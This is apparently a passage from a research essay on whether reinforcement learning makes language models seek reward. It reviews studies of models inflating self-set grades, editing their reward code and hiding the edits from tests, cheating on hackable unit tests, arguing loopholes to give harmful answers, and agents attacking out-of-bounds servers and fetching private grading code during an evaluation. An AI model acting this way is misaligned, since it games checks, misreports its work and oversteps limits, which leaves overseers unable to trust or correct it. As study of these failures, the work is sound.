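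This is reward tampering in the report's sense, since the model sets its own reward, but it need not involve seeking reward. The update would reinforce high grades even in a model with no information about what the grades were for. Africa and Ting didn't test whether the models would lower their grades after learning that someone else now set the reward. Mistral still got 75% of arithmetic problems right while inflating its grades, so it was still doing the task.

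A model's own judgement can be a safe reward if training can't change it. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two models of 7 and 8 billion weights to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". In one version, the reward depended on whether an answer matched the majority answer among samples from the untrained model. Training couldn't inflate the grade, because those samples came from a fixed copy. On new questions, models trained this way did about as well on average as models trained with the correct answers. Current-function planning works for a similar reason, since the agent's later changes don't affect the function that scores its plans.

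### What a model learns from a flawed judge

Most of the 814 training runs by Yue and Vance used an outside grader, often another language model. They used GRPO, with a reward of 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know". Yue and Vance wanted to know which of the grader's mistakes the trained model would carry over to new questions.

When the grader's mistakes were specific to single answers, what the model learned from them mostly didn't carry over to new questions. One artificial grader accepted a randomly chosen but fixed 35% of wrong answers. On the training questions, it accepted 83% to 85% of the trained model's wrong answers, because the model had memorised which ones it would accept. On new questions it accepted 35% to 36%, about the rate expected by chance.

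A judge's mistakes about a whole kind of question did affect Llama's answers to new questions. One strict judge tended to reject correct answers about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. Llama gave only twelve such answers in 750 training questions, and the judge rejected eleven of them. Llama had also known 187 such capitals that were not in the training questions, but after training it refused to give 98% of them. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama got 94% of the refused capitals right, so it had not forgotten them.

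Across four strict judges, Llama also refused 62% to 95% of the former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted. A model that could predict its judge's verdicts would have refused only the answers that the judge would reject. Limited information could explain some of this, since seeing eleven of twelve answers rejected could be reasonable grounds for predicting another rejection. In another test, Yue and Vance set the verdicts on those twelve answers by hand and rejected only four. Correct answers then earned an average of 0.67, more than the 0.5 for refusing, yet Llama still refused 85% of the unseen capitals it was able to name.

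The model seems to have learned a crude rule about former states, much as the CoinRun agent learned to run right. The judge's preferences shaped the model's behaviour, but the model did not learn to track the judge. But these were small models answering short questions, and they had far less opportunity to reason about the judge than o3 does.

The experiment can't show whether GRPO produces less reward-seeking than REINFORCE, which Africa and Ting used, because the two studies also differ in their tasks and graders. A fair comparison would keep the model, tasks and grader the same and change only the update rule.

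### Teaching good values first

Training on flawed graders may make a model seek reward, and a developer might try to prevent this by teaching the model good values first. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught gpt-oss-20b a short constitution whose rules included avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. They used invented documents, worked examples and reinforcement learning with a judge that rewarded following the constitution. They then trained the model with further reinforcement learning that rewarded breaking the rules.

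In one case, the further training used coding tasks that could be hacked. The models were then tested on problems whose unit tests contradicted the instructions, so that only cheating could pass them. The ordinary gpt-oss-20b's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The models with the constitution also learned to cheat, and continuing to reward the constitution during this stage didn't reduce the cheating. They still cheated less than the ordinary model on short writing tasks that looked nothing like the training.

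In the other case, training rewarded the model for answering harmful requests written as maths problems. Halfway through, the models with the constitution gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the ordinary model, but by the end the rates were similar. In 92% of their harmful answers, the models with the constitution argued that their rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv is only a small weapon. The ordinary model did this in 34%.

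A model that only wanted to satisfy its grader would not need such excuses. Khursheed and colleagues had trained their models to consult the rules while reasoning, and the rewarded answers may have been those in which the model found a loophole. If so, training reinforced the search for loopholes, just as it can reinforce guesses about hidden tests. Alternatively, the model may have already made its choice and written the argument to justify it. Either way, a model can learn to do what a bad grader rewards while still reasoning about its own principles.

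### Has a model met Turner's criteria?

Turner's prediction fails only if standard reinforcement learning produces a system that reliably picks reward over the task and also tries to influence the reward signal. He also requires the result to appear in a peer-reviewed paper, a major lab's technical report or a credible replication.

Turner cites as support *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, which Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. They trained a Claude model on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Early tasks rewarded flattery, and later ones rewarded altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. Then they gave the model access to the code that computed its reward. It edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14%), and in 7 of these it also changed the tests that could have exposed the edit. Turner gives a lower count of 8 in about 33,000.

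People were surprised at the time that the model changed the code at all, since it had not been trained on that step. How rarely it did so matters more for Turner's prediction. But the experiment tested a 2024 model, and a reward-seeking model might leave the code alone because it found no safe way to change it.

None of the newer results meets all the criteria. The late o3 checkpoint broke its promise in order to finish the task, so it wasn't giving up the task for reward. It came closer when it ignored a user's request for an odd number because the grader rewarded even ones, but that was a selected transcript, and the model didn't try to change how the grader worked. Redwood Research's models did tamper with the tests that determined their reward, and they learned this from ordinary training on coding tasks. But they weren't given a choice between honest work that brings no reward and a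 way to raise their reward without doing the work. Meeting the criteria would require offering such a model that choice over many kinds of task.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although they acknowledged in their reasoning that this was out of bounds, as Khursheed and colleagues note. METR, which evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration…* (August 2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. According to OpenAI, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents went on to change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code.

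That looks much more like an attempt to influence the scoring process than writing test answers into code does. It doesn't settle Turner's prediction, because it happened in an evaluation and doesn't show how often the agents would choose reward over the task. But it makes the low rate of tampering in 2024 a poor guide to what current agents will do.

### Are models imitating stories about AI?

Turner's second prediction allows for a rival explanation, that models seek reward because they imitate stories about reward-seeking AI. Evidence against this explanation could come from a model trained without any text about AI, from an existing model whose stereotype of the misbehaving AI has been removed, or from an analysis that traces the behaviour to training.

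Stories alone can't explain the differences among the o3 checkpoints or between the two versions of gpt-oss-120b. All four o3 checkpoints came from the same training run and started with the same knowledge of stories, yet the later ones followed the grader more. The two versions of gpt-oss-120b also share their earlier training, and the gap between them appeared after training that rewarded hacks.

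Stories about AI could still explain where the behaviour began. If imitating them makes a model occasionally think about its grader, and doing so helps it score well, reinforcement learning will strengthen the tendency. Højmark and colleagues can't rule this out, because they didn't vary what the models had read about AI before reinforcement learning. The gap that gpt-oss-120b showed before anyone trained it to hack might come from these stories, from OpenAI's training, or from a bias in the documents.

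Anthropic's measurements also suggest that training does more than bring out a role the model already knew. A model playing a reward-seeking machine would presumably do so wherever it worked. Instead, awareness of the grader was concentrated in training tasks where exploiting the grader could increase reward. It was much less common in training tasks that offered little to exploit, and it was low in everyday coding. A tendency to adopt the role when a task looks like a test could explain the low rate in everyday coding, but not the difference between the two kinds of training tasks.
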